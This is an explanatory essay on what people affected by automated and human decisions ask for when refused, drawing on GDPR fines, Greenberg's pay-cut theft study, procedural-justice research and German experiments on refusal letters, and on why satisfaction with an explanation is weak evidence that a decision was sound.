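# Why people ask AI decision makers for explanations, and what satisfies them

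## What affected people ask for when a decision goes against them

Banks, employers, schools and governments use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a visa or a course of treatment. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about. After an *adverse decision*, such as a refusal, a lower grade or a dismissal, that person often asks why. Psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have tried to work out what kind of answer would be adequate.

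In a German case, a man applied online to Deutsche Kreditbank for a credit card, giving his income, occupation and personal details. The bank's algorithm combined his answers with data from outside sources, applied criteria the bank had set beforehand, and rejected him without a specific reason. *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, by Moldova's data protection authority, the NCPDP, describes these steps and adds that the man doubted the result because he had a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked the bank to explain, it sent him general information about scoring but nothing about his own case, according to *Bank fined for GDPR breach*, a summary by the law firm MTR Legal. He complained to Berlin's data protection authority, which fined the bank €300,000 in May 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of such fines.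 The fine was for withholding the reasons and did not settle whether the refusal itself was a mistake.

Hamburg's data protection authority reported a similar case in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). A finance company automatically refused cards to several customers with good credit, failed to answer them adequately when they asked for reasons, and was fined €492,000.

### Four requests in one question

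The man in Berlin may have wanted to know which facts counted against him. He may have wanted the bank to correct an error, since the outside data could have been out of date or about somebody else. Perhaps he wanted to know what to change before he applied again. Or he may have thought that a bank owes an answer to any customer it turns down, whatever the answer is.

The first three requests match the aims that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set for explanations of automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which are to help the person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. The fourth has an older basis in legal theory. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's idea that giving people reasons treats them as autonomous, and that coercing them without reasons denies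 their standing. On this view, reasons may matter most where no appeal exists. For example, people can read a supreme court's reasons and criticise them in public even though they can't appeal against its decision.

All four came up in three-hour workshops that Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) ran for *A cold, technical decision-maker* with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said. Another wanted to know what to do "so the computer will smile upon me". A third would accept any result if someone explained how the system had reached it. But some saw no need for an explanation of a fine for running a red light, and one participant, who didn't expect to understand the explanation, preferred the most accurate system as long as it came with an appeal.

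In practice the requests arrive tangled together. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, read posts on the discussion site Reddit by people dealing with Canada's visa system. One post concerned a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He had declared C$1,500 for the stay, and the refusal letter called his finances insufficient for the purpose of travel. "Is this not enough?" the post asked. That could be a request for the threshold, a suspicion that the officer had misread the application, or preparation for a second attempt. Das and colleagues found that such posts often sought clarification and ways to strengthen a new application, and did not outright dispute the refusal. (Software sorts these applications and approves some applicants' eligibility, but officers make every refusal. People ask the same things of human decisions.)

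Whether an answer is useful depends on what the person is asking for. "Raise your income by 10 per cent" helps someone planning a new application, but it is worse than useless to someone whose file contains another person's debts, because it leads her to fix the wrong thing.

### Affected people are not users

A *user*, such as a loan officer, doctor or hiring manager, operates the system or acts on its output. Langer and Valera (2024) point out in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* that most research on explanations has studied users, and they doubt that its findings apply to the people affected by decisions. A loan officer can ignore the system's recommendation, but the applicant is subject to it. The officer may also have seen hundreds of outputs and learned where the system goes wrong, while the applicant sees only one.

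The purpose of an explanation depends on who receives it. Suppose the system recommends refusing a newly qualified surgeon because of a short employment history. An officer who reads that reason can override the recommendation, but the surgeon can't. A researcher can test officers by counting how often an explanation helps them reject a bad recommendation, but there is no equivalent count for applicants. Officers and applicants can also have different interests. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes users as buffers between the system and more vulnerable people, and warns that users may have no incentive to take those people's side.

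### How people judge a decision

Research on justice in organisations separates several judgements that people usually group under the word "fair". *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgements of the outcome, of the process, and of the explanation and respect people receive. The table lists these and three related terms, with examples adapted from the credit card case.

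| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive justice | How fair people judge the outcome itself to be | "With my income I should have got the card." |
| Procedural justice | How fair people judge the process behind the decision to be | "They apply different rules to different customers." |
| Informational justice | How adequate and truthful people judge the reasons to be | "They told me about scoring in general and nothing about me." |
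| Outcome favourability | How good or bad the result is for the person judging it | A refusal is bad for him even if he deserved it. |
| Voice | The chance to put one's side to the decision maker, whether or not it changes the result | A call in which he can explain an old debt |
| Algorithm aversion | Preferring a human decision even when an algorithm does as well or better | He moves to a bank whose loan officer makes more mistakes. |

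The three kinds of justice in the table are all perceptions. Lindermayr and colleagues note that a system can pass every formal fairness test and still seem unjust to people. The reverse can also happen. Psychologists have theories of why fair treatment makes people accept bad news, and they usually list voice and understandable reasons among the causes.

### Explanations, and what people can do with them

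A *feature explanation* names the factors that counted most, such as "due to insufficient monthly income" in one of the letters that Langer and Valera wrote for their study. A *counterfactual explanation* says what would have had to be different. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells someone who earns £30,000 that it refused their loan but would have approved it if they earned £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation states which values led to the model's result and which other values would have led to a different one, with everything else unchanged. A bank can find such explanations by varying the inputs and watching the output, without examining how the model works internally.

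An *empty explanation* is phrased as a reason but gives no information about the decision. "We refused you because you did not meet our criteria" is an example, and general information about scoring is nearly as empty. A *faithful explanation* correctly reports what produced the decision. For example, a refusal letter that cites a recorded default is faithful if that default is what made the score too low.

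Even a true explanation can mislead, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of Kenji, a job applicant who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The employer could tell him only about the experience. That would be *fairwashing*, making an unfair system look fair through the explanation given for it. Kenji can't easily rule this out. A model might not respond to race alone or sex alone yet still favour white men, so someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well. If each characteristic counts as one yes-or-no change, two characteristics require three tests and five require thirty-one.

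Kenji's options depend on which sentence he gets. *Recourse* is what a person can do to get a better result next time, such as working another year before reapplying. *Contestability* is the practical ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it changed, for instance by proving that race made the difference. Huang and Grote observe that the two need different facts. Advice for next time has to concern things a person can change, while grounds for a challenge often concern things that nobody can change and no employer should consider. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse assumes the decision is right, while contestability assumes it may be wrong.

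Information alone does not make a decision contestable. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and a remedy. The second look is usually *human review*, in which a person who can change an individual automated decision examines it again. For example, a bank employee might open the file, find that a default on it belongs to someone else, and grant the card. According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, software deactivated Uber drivers' accounts from 2018 to 2022 and no human looked at the cases. Uber has appealed against the fine. *Human oversight* is the wider term for the ways people watch, check, correct or stop a system. A bank exercises oversight when it rechecks a sample of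 refusals every month and switches the model off if errors climb, even if no customer ever complains.

### Satisfied, faithfully informed, correctly treated

Whether the person is satisfied, whether the explanation is faithful, and whether the decision was correct are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Correctness is the hardest of the three to define, and Freiesleben and colleagues give it two precise senses. In lending, let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches *y*. Since lenders can't know *y* in advance, they can only look at the applicant's features *x* and lend when the probability of repayment, *p(x)*, exceeds some threshold *τ*. A decision that follows this rule, using the true probability and the true features, is *epistemically correct*. The actual decision uses the model's estimate of *p* and whatever data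 the bank has on file, and either may be inaccurate.

Suppose *τ* is 0.9 and a hundred applicants each have a 0.85 chance of repaying. The rule refuses them all. Every refusal is epistemically correct, but about 85 are normatively wrong because those applicants would have repaid. Another applicant has true features that give her a 0.95 chance, but her file contains a stranger's default, so the model returns 0.6. The refusal is epistemically wrong, and she can show this by having the record corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues count wrong data as one of three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision. The others are equally good models that disagree about the person, and neglected facts that would overrule the prediction.

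Both senses measure the decision against the lender's own standards, so neither covers a standard that is itself improper. A model might predict well and still reject people because of their race. A real fault can therefore lie in the data, the model or the standard.

Suppose the bank tells the woman whose file contains a stranger's default that it refused her because of her income. She finds this plausible and is satisfied, although the explanation is false and the decision is wrong. If the letter cites the default instead, the explanation is faithful, but the decision is still wrong and she is furious. Another applicant has debts he could never service, so the bank is right to refuse him, but his letter cites a recent change of address to which the model gave no weight. He is angry and misinformed, even though the decision was correct.

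The furious woman is the best placed of the three, because her letter gave her what she needed to find the fault. The contented version of her will never look for it. Even a faithful explanation does not show that the decision was right. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which describes what the system used to generate its output, from a justification, which gives the reasons the decision is right.

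Each of the cases that follow therefore has to answer four questions:

1. What did the affected people ask for?
2. What satisfied them, if anything did?
3. Was there a real fault?
4. Could the same satisfaction have come about with the fault left in place?

Satisfaction is evidence of a sound decision only to the extent that sound decisions satisfy people more often than faulty ones do. If a bank's well-phrased letter satisfies seven in ten refused applicants whether or not their files are accurate, the bank can't use their satisfaction to tell which files contain errors.

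### How researchers measure satisfaction

Researchers most often ask people to imagine a decision and then rate it. Langer and Valera told participants that they wanted to buy a house and that AI systems at five banks had all refused them a loan. Participants read five rejection letters in random order, identical except for the explanation, and rated each one on five-point scales before reading the next. The items measured fairness ("I think that the decision itself was fair"), informational justice ("Were explanations regarding the decision reasonable?") and procedural justice ("Have those procedures been free of bias?").

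The strength of this design is that only the explanation changes, so a difference in ratings can be attributed to it. But someone who has read a short letter from an imaginary bank cannot know whether its procedures are free of bias, so their answer to that question is only an impression.

People responding to imagined decisions also can't draw on knowledge of their own lives. The man in Berlin grew suspicious because he knew his income and his credit score. A participant playing a part has no real file to compare with the letter, so the study cannot show whether an explanation would have helped her catch a mistake. She also doesn't stand to lose a house, and she sees five letters side by side where a real applicant would usually see one. Woodruff and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own workshops, where most participants did not think of the scenarios as common in their daily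 lives and might have reacted differently to something familiar.

The alternative is to study what people do after real decisions, by counting appeals, complaints and protests or by reading what they write to one another. The stakes are real and appealing takes effort, so an appeal is good evidence that somebody minded the decision, but not that the decision was wrong, since people also appeal against correct ones. The absence of an appeal shows even less, because people may not know that they can appeal or may not have the time. One applicant in the Canadian posts, who wanted their parents there for a birth, hesitated to apply again for fear that another refusal would hurt later chances. Online posts are also limited because they come only from people who chose to write.

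People's behaviour also gives little evidence of mistakes in their favour. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) suggests that people may ask for less after a favourable decision, although such a decision may also need checking for accuracy and fairness. A customer who gets a credit card because of an error in the file has little reason to ask why.

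## A pay cut with and without reasons

After losing two large contracts, a manufacturing company in the American Midwest needed to reduce its payroll. It cut everyone's pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants instead of dismissing anyone. Pay stayed the same at a third plant, which did not depend on those contracts. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, used the cuts to test whether a good explanation changes what people do about a loss. Software played no part in the decision, but the workers lost real money, and Greenberg could measure what they did about it as well as how they rated it.

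Plant A was randomly chosen to get the full explanation. The company president met the staff for about 90 minutes, showed them charts of the lost revenue, and promised that the cut would affect everyone equally and prevent layoffs. "It hurts me to take away what you've worked so hard for," the president told them. Questions took about an hour, and every answer included an expression of regret.

At Plant B, a vice president met with workers for about 15 minutes and told them the size of the cut, how long it should last and that the lost contracts had caused it. The vice president offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. The workers got a reason for the cut, but no figures to support it and no apology or other sign that management was sorry.

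Greenberg measured theft with the company's own figure for shrinkage, which is the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock missing after accounting for known waste, sales, use and depreciation. Staff from headquarters who did not know what Greenberg expected to find counted the stock every week for 30 weeks, which covered the cut and the ten weeks on either side of it. Every two weeks, the workers also filled in questionnaires about how fair their pay was. The table gives the results for the weeks of the cut.

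| Plant | Explanation | Stock missing | Fairness of own pay, before and during the cut (scale 20 to 90) | Resignations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full and apologetic | 5.7% | 61, then 60 | 1 |
| B | Curt | 8.9% | 57, then 40 | 12 |
| C | No cut | 3.7% | 61, then 61 | 0 |

The three plants had similar theft rates before the cut and after normal pay returned. During the cut, Plant B lost 5.2 percentage points more stock than the comparison plant. Plant A, where the president had explained the cut, lost 2 points more than the comparison plant, so its extra loss was about 60% smaller than Plant B's.

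Theft at Plant A still rose significantly during the pay cut, although the workers there rated their pay as almost exactly as fair as before. Someone who had seen only the questionnaires would have concluded that the explanation had removed the grievance altogether.

### Doubts about the study, and what came after

Each treatment was tested in only one plant. Thirty weekly counts track changes in that plant, but they can't establish that another plant would change in the same way. Greenberg concedes that the plants may have differed beforehand, for instance in how strongly workers disapproved of stealing or whether they believed the cut would be temporary.

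The two meetings also differed in almost everything at once. Plant A got more information, more sympathy, more time and a more senior speaker, and any of these could have made the difference. Nobody can go back and check what the workers heard, because the company insisted on destroying the videotapes and never let Greenberg keep the charts. (Before that, 112 students watched the tapes, and nearly all agreed that the speaker at Plant A gave more information and showed more remorse.)

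The theft figures cover whole plants, so they can't be matched to individuals. Some of the 12 people who resigned from Plant B may have taken tools when they left. The fairness ratings also exclude those 12 and come from only 30 of the plant's 53 workers, so they probably understate how angry people were.

The paper also contains small statistical errors. Each plant supplied thirty theft figures, but the tests for Plants A and C use sample sizes that match the number of employees who completed questionnaires. The result reported for Plant A would still be significant at the usual threshold with thirty observations.

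Later research deals with some of these problems. In *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, Greenberg (1993) had 102 students do clerical work in a laboratory and underpaid some of them. He separately varied the quality of the reasons and how considerate the experimenter was, then measured how much money students took beyond what he owed them. Better reasons and more considerate treatment each reduced theft among the underpaid. In *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) report that the two effects add up, so an explanation works best with both. That fits *Justice at the millennium*, a review of 183 studies by Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in which informational justice and respectful treatment were related but each helped predict people's reactions.

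*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of employees at 18 fast food restaurants, fits Greenberg's results less well. Ratings of procedural justice helped predict how much theft employees had seen, but ratings of pay fairness and of personal treatment did not. The survey relied on what employees said they had noticed, so it is weaker evidence than a stock count, but it is a reason to doubt that treating employees kindly reliably reduces theft.

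The factory study doesn't establish whether satisfaction with an explanation is evidence that the decision was sound. Both plants had the same pay cut for the same stated reason, so the workers' different reactions can't reflect how sound the cut was. Greenberg had only the company's word that the cut was necessary. He also helped the two speakers plan their remarks and prepare key sentences, which is normal in an experiment but shows that a company can rehearse an apology. Greenberg warns that explanations work only if people perceive them as honest, but a skilled liar can seem honest too. An employer with healthy accounts might have calmed Plant A just as well with misleading charts.

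### Being heard

The workers at both plants could ask questions but had no say in the cut. Research on voice began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, whose experiments MacCoun (2005) reviews in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*. Thibaut and Walker (1975) distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the power to shape what evidence and arguments the decision maker hears. People who bargain keep both kinds of control. In a court where each side presents its own case, they control only the process. When an inquisitor investigates and then rules, they control neither.

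Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students without using words like "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority said the fairest was the adversarial one, in which each side argues its case. Other researchers got the same result in European countries whose courts use the inquisitorial model. But when Thibaut and Walker compared the facts that came out under each procedure with all the facts available in the experiment, they found that the adversarial procedure, the students' favourite, gave the decision maker a more distorted selection.

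People act on this preference when something is at stake. In the 1980s New Jersey began sending car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to short arbitration hearings, whose result either side could reject. Officials hoped to reduce the courts' workload, but private settlements fell from 92 to 45 per cent of cases because people who would have settled now wanted a hearing. When asked why, they ranked telling their side of the story above winning.

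Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether letting people give their views helps even when it can't change the decision. Students did a work task for which an experimenter set a demanding target. One group had no chance to comment. A second group gave its views on a provisional target, and the experimenter then lowered it. A third group was told that the target was final, gave its views anyway, and was then told the same target again in a calm and reassuring tone.

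The second group gave the highest fairness ratings, but these are hard to interpret because it also got an easier target. The third group is more informative because it had the same target as the group with no voice. Its members knew the target was fixed, yet they rated the procedure as fairer than the no-voice group did. They also felt they had more control, although they had none.

### Procedure matters most to people who lose

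Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 samples of people reacting to events such as layoffs, verdicts and rejected job applications. The usual finding was that fair procedure makes a large difference after a bad outcome and a small one after a good outcome. Let *O* be how good the outcome is, *P* how fair the procedure seems, and *R* how favourably the person reacts. The pattern is then roughly

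*R* = *a* + *bO* + *cP* − *dOP*,

with *b*, *c* and *d* positive. One more unit of fair procedure raises *R* by *c* − *dO*, which shrinks as the outcome improves. Read the other way, a bad outcome does less damage when the procedure is fair.

A study by Schaubroeck, May and Brown (1994) shows this for a year-long pay freeze at a manufacturing plant. Half of the participants attended workshops that explained how and why management had reached the decision but did nothing about the hardship it caused. Among those who did not attend, people who suffered more hardship trusted the company less, while among those who did, trust had no relation to hardship. Everyone worked at the same plant, so differences between sites can't explain the result as they might in Greenberg's study.

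There is a less interesting explanation for some of these results. In one simulated trial, people who won under an unfair procedure already averaged 8.83 on a nine-point scale, so a fair procedure could hardly have raised their ratings. Losers under the same procedure averaged 1.45 and had plenty of room. Brockner and Wiesenfeld checked for this and found the pattern on measures where winners were nowhere near the top. They did not calculate an average effect size, because the studies measured reactions as different as theft and loyalty, and they list several studies with no such pattern or the opposite one. (Researchers have since tested it with decisions made by AI.)

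The pattern also reverses when people rate themselves. The outcome affects their self-esteem more when the procedure is fair, so a person can accept a refusal and still think less of herself. This is presumably because someone who fails a test she considers fair has nobody else to blame.

The main source on explanations in particular is *To justify or excuse?*, by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), a meta-analysis of 54 samples. They found that explanations strongly affected how just people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. The effects were larger after bad outcomes, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review would suggest, and larger for excuses than for justifications. Someone making an excuse admits that the event is bad but denies responsibility for it, while someone offering a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the event is less bad than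 it looks or serves a higher purpose. Greenberg's company president did both, blaming the lost contracts and pointing to the jobs the cut would save.

The advantage of excuses is a problem for anyone who wants to find faulty decisions, because the people most at fault have the most to gain from blaming circumstances. But *Explanations*, a study of customers after a service failure, found that excuses and apologies worked better than justifications only when customers thought the explanation was good.

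Fair treatment also predicts some real choices. MacCoun reports a study of injury and other civil claims in which people could accept an arbitrator's award or go on to trial. Perceived fairness had a standardised coefficient of 0.47 with acceptance, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with an increase of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance. The coefficient for the size of the award was 0.20. In a Californian survey of encounters with police and courts, trust in the authority had a coefficient of 0.46 with accepting the result but only 0.12 with complying. These are correlations, but they suggest that fair treatment may affect what people say about a decision more than what they do.

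### Why people care about the process

Thibaut and Walker thought that people value process because it helps them get a better result. This explains why people want to speak before a decision more than after it. It also explains the pay freeze study if, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest, fair procedures lead people to expect better treatment in future, so that a single loss matters less. It is harder to explain why students felt better after commenting on a target that was already fixed. They may have believed they had some influence, and their ratings of control support this. But an earlier analysis by Earley and Lind (1987) suggested that voice makes a procedure seem fairer for some reason other than perceived control. The effect of the apology in Greenberg's study is also hard to explain, since nobody at Plant A could have thought that the president's regret would restore their pay.

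Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler proposed instead that people read their treatment as a sign of their standing in the group, so they take being ignored to mean that they don't count. If so, a polite hearing has value even if it changes nothing, and it should matter more to people when it comes from an authority whose group they feel part of. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) found this among union members in conflicts with their supervisors. Members were generally more willing to accept their supervisor's decision when the procedure was fair, except for those who identified strongly with a minority group and weakly with American society.

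Standing does not seem to be the only reason respect matters, though. In experiments by van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, respect mattered less to people who already knew that the authority was trustworthy. They argue that when people lack better information about whether they can trust an authority, they use the fairness of its procedure as a guide. Voice also had weaker effects when participants knew what other people had received, or learned their own result before they learned about the procedure.

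This third theory does not easily explain why the effects rarely disappear, or why people who have already lost in court still care so much about how the court treated them. MacCoun also points out that most direct tests were done in laboratories, and that nobody knows how often their special conditions occur elsewhere. For example, a rejected loan applicant usually learns the result first, which should weaken the effect. But she seldom knows how the bank treated similar applicants or whether to trust the bank, which should strengthen the effect.

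The three theories can all be partly right, and each allows a person to be satisfied with a wrong decision. She may overestimate her influence, or receive real respect from someone who has misread her file. The trust theory is the most worrying for oversight, because it implies that people rely on the procedure precisely when they can't check the result.

### Can fair treatment keep people quiet?

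Cohen (1985) warned that employers, whose interests conflict with those of their staff, may offer limited participation to win loyalty. In "Let Them Eat Due Process", Haney (1991) complained that the American concern with procedure distracts from large inequalities. MacCoun discusses both under the heading of "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing how the system works against them. He also cites the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote in 1952 about how con artists "cool the mark out", meaning they help the victim accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought complaint departments in shops did something similar.

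MacCoun describes a settlement conference in an injury case where the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom, sat her on the witness chair and listened to her story. She then accepted the settlement. Her acceptance doesn't show whether the settlement was good, because the lawyers had fixed the terms before the hearing. In another example, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

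There is evidence that good manners keep people from contesting decisions. Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000) surveyed 996 people who had been fired or laid off. How employers treated them at the end was a better predictor of whether they filed a wrongful termination claim than how much money they could expect from it. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal. Some of that saving may come from avoiding claims without merit, but the company also saves money when a worker with a strong case doesn't file because her manager was kind.

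MacCoun does not think this discredits fair procedure, which helps people with conflicting interests live together. He is also uneasy about scholars telling ordinary people that they have misunderstood their own lives. He suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it actually produces results. In the judge's case, that would mean asking whether anything the plaintiff said could have changed the terms.

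The best reply to the critics is that people reject some sham explanations. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment by Skarlicki, Folger and Gee (2004) in which participants judged bad news less fair when it came with a polite message or an apology that lacked substance than when it came with no message. They also suspected manipulation. A weak excuse for a diversity policy also did worse than no explanation. In a study by Davidson and Friedman (1998), an excuse did not reduce the sense of injustice among Black respondents who read about a manager's mistreatment of a Black employee. The researchers attributed this partly to the respondents' own experience of injustice.

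This answers only part of the objection, because it concerns shams that people notice. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students did not rebel even though the experimenter had told them that their views could not change the target. The researchers expected voice to work even better when a decision maker hides that it has no effect. People can also misjudge sincerity, and some accept even empty explanations that justify their low position.

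Independent evidence about the result is better protection. In experiments by Skitka and Houston (2001), people who read about an ambiguous criminal case judged the verdict partly by whether the defendant had received due process. When people had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they called a conviction unfair however good the trial had been. The workers at Plant A had no independent evidence about their employer's finances, only charts the company had prepared for the meeting.

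## A refused public place, decided by a person or a machine

At Greenberg's factory, people made and explained the decision. For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) wrote refusal letters from German public authorities. They signed some with an official's name, attributed the rest to a computer, and varied how much of a reason each letter gave.

Researchers recruited 4,250 adults who roughly matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three applicants, all of whom were refused. Ms L wants a bilingual daycare place for her three-year-old within walking distance of home. M, an asylum seeker from Afghanistan, lives in a reception centre in Cologne and asks to move to one in Hamburg, where his sister lives. A, a graduate in business psychology, applies for a master's degree in psychology in Düsseldorf.

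Each participant saw the same kind of reason and the same kind of decision maker in all three cases, so unlike Langer and Valera's participants, they could not compare a good letter with a bad one. The human letters ended "Yours sincerely, Meyer", while the automated ones had no signature and came with a notice that the decision came about "completely automatically and without human involvement".

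After each case, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The two ratings correlated so closely (0.88) that Henning and Langenbach averaged them. The table shows what each version of Ms L's letter added to the bare refusal, and the results for all three cases together.

| Reason | Addition to Ms L's letter | Gain over no reason, human | Gain over no reason, automated | Human advantage |
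|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | – | 0.56 |
| Empty | The allocation is "based on the applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Rule | Places depend on the "capacities of the selected daycare facilities" | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Rule and counterfactual | She could have had an offer from centres "further away from your place of residence" | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Rule and cause | At the centres she chose "there is currently no daycare place available" | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.17 |

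(The gains adjust for age, gender, education and parenthood, while the last column compares plain averages, so the columns don't match exactly.)

Reasons about the applicant's own case raised the ratings most, and raised them more for the computer than for the official. With no reason, the official's refusal averaged 3.22 and the computer's 2.66. An individual reason removed most of that difference. The computer's refusal with an individual reason scored slightly higher than the official's with an empty reason, at about 3.8 against 3.6.

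People were still not clearly satisfied. Even the highest-rated letter, in which an official gave the cause, averaged about 4, the midpoint of the scale. A good reason moved people from thinking the refusal was somewhat unfair to having no strong view.

The sentence about applicable regulations produced nearly half as much improvement as a real reason when an official signed the letter, and a quarter as much when a computer had decided. An authority could print that sentence under any refusal, including a mistaken one, so the improvement it produced can't be evidence about the decision.

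### Letters that people liked more than they should have

The three cases differ in ways that the averages don't show. In the university case, an empty explanation from the official, Meyer, did as well as an individual one, while the computer's individual explanation scored clearly higher than its empty one. Participants apparently assumed that Meyer had looked at the application properly, although nothing in the letter showed it, and did not assume the same of the computer.

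When an official signed the letter, stating the university's rule without applying it to the applicant earned lower ratings than the empty explanation. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the rule was too long, which is plausible. But the letter also gave a grade limit of 2.10, and participants had just read that the applicant's grade was 1.90. Lower grades are better in Germany, so she seemed to qualify. The letter covered the requirement she had failed only by referring to the admission regulations, and only the individual letters explained that she had 8 credits in biological psychology where she needed 10. If this is why the ratings fell, participants marked the letter down for an apparent mistake that they could not have noticed in the empty letter.

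The daycare case shows a similar conflict between what pleases people and what helps them. The cause scored clearly higher than the counterfactual, with a gain of 1.46 against 1.06. Yet the counterfactual is more useful to a mother who still needs a place, since she can learn from it to look further from home. Perhaps it sounded like blame for being choosy. In the other two cases, the two kinds of reason did about equally well.

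German authorities normally have to give reasons for written decisions. Henning and Langenbach also point out that the Administrative Procedure Act makes an exception for some automated decisions, even though reasons made the most difference for automated decisions in this experiment.

### What the participants could not know

None of the three stories contains a fault, and participants would hardly have been able to spot one, because they had no list of free daycare places and no record of the graduate's credits. If an official had overlooked an empty place in one of Ms L's three centres, her letter would have been the same, and there is no reason to think participants would have rated it lower.

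Participants were also judging other people's cases, and the data are only weak evidence of how much this matters. Parents rated the daycare refusal 0.15 points lower than people without children, but people with experience of daycare allocation, their own or that of someone close to them, rated it 0.21 points higher. Since participants received letters without asking for anything, the experiment can't show what refused applicants want to know.

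Another problem with comparing the official and the computer is that the human letters ended with a name, while the automated ones included a statement that no human had taken part. Some people may have reacted more to that statement than to the automation. The gap might be smaller if an authority didn't mention that it had automated its decisions, but people would then not know how their cases had been decided.

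Individual reasons raised the computer's ratings more than the official's, but this was an exploratory finding that Henning and Langenbach had not predicted. They checked whether the official's ratings had no room left to rise, and found that few answers were near the top of the scale. Their cases had clear criteria, so it is an open question whether a reason would help as much in a decision that calls for discretion.

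### An experiment in which explanations changed nothing

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, got a very different result from 929 people in Germany. Participants dealt with four situations: the allocation of tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. An AI system supposedly made every decision, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with human decision makers.

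The researchers went to some trouble to make it feel real. Participants chose a username, received a fictional home and workplace, and watched a countdown while 40 other people supposedly joined. They then entered their preferences. Next came one of three screens about how the system worked:

- an empty placeholder;
- a short description of the factors, such as the desired task, experience and preferred style of work, which the system had weighed against the available capacity;
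- a long technical account with a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of what the other participants wanted.

Finally, participants learned whether they had got the option they asked for. Outcomes were assigned at random, so that each participant got the option in two situations and was refused it in two.

Winning raised the rating of the outcome's fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale. It also raised the rating of the *procedure* by 0.83 points, although the procedure was identical for winners and losers. Trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system all rose as well. For comparison, winning was worth about 28 per cent of the scale's length when the two fairness ratings are averaged, while Henning and Langenbach's best reason was worth about 20 per cent for the computer and 14 per cent for the official. (The questions and samples differ,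 so this is only a rough guide.)

The descriptions of the system had no overall effect on any rating. Esch and colleagues tested for effects using a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a model that includes an effect than one that leaves it out. They counted anything above 5 as conclusive evidence for an effect and anything below 0.2 as conclusive evidence against. The factor was 0.003 or lower for the descriptions on every measure, while the factor for winning had more than 150 digits.

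They had expected the short description to do best, and to matter most to people who lost, in line with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding that procedure matters more after bad outcomes. The evidence went against that too, with Bayes factors of about 0.01 or lower. However, among people who lost, those who saw the task as mechanical judged the result fairer than those who thought it needed human qualities, and this difference was largest after the technical account. So the descriptions may have mattered to some people in some situations, but not in a way that would help a designer choose one.

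The near-zero figures may overstate the evidence that the descriptions had no effect. Bayes factors depend on what the researchers assume beforehand about how large an effect could be, and Esch and colleagues kept their software's default assumptions. Vague assumptions favour the conclusion of no effect. Still, a large benefit from the descriptions would probably have shown up.

### Why the two experiments disagree

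The most likely reason is that the two teams explained different things. Henning and Langenbach's strongest letters explained why the applicant got that particular answer. Esch and colleagues described how the system worked, and they say they did not address why it made the decision. An applicant who was refused an allotment garden learns little about why from a diagram of a neural network.

Two other experiments fit this reading. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) gave 921 people rejection letters for a job, some of which compared them with other candidates on objective criteria. This comparison, which gives a reason for the individual result, raised ratings of the outcome, the process and the way the company had treated the applicant. *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025) includes an experiment in which 483 people went through a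 simulated assessment for a trainee job. Transparency about the decision increased trust only among those who were turned down. Esch and colleagues had looked for this interaction but did not find it.

But the distinction between reasons and methods can't be the whole answer. If it were, neither Henning and Langenbach's bare rule nor the empty explanation should have done much better than the short description in the other experiment. The bare rule didn't explain the individual result either, yet it added 0.34 points for the official and 0.48 for the computer, and even the empty explanation added something.

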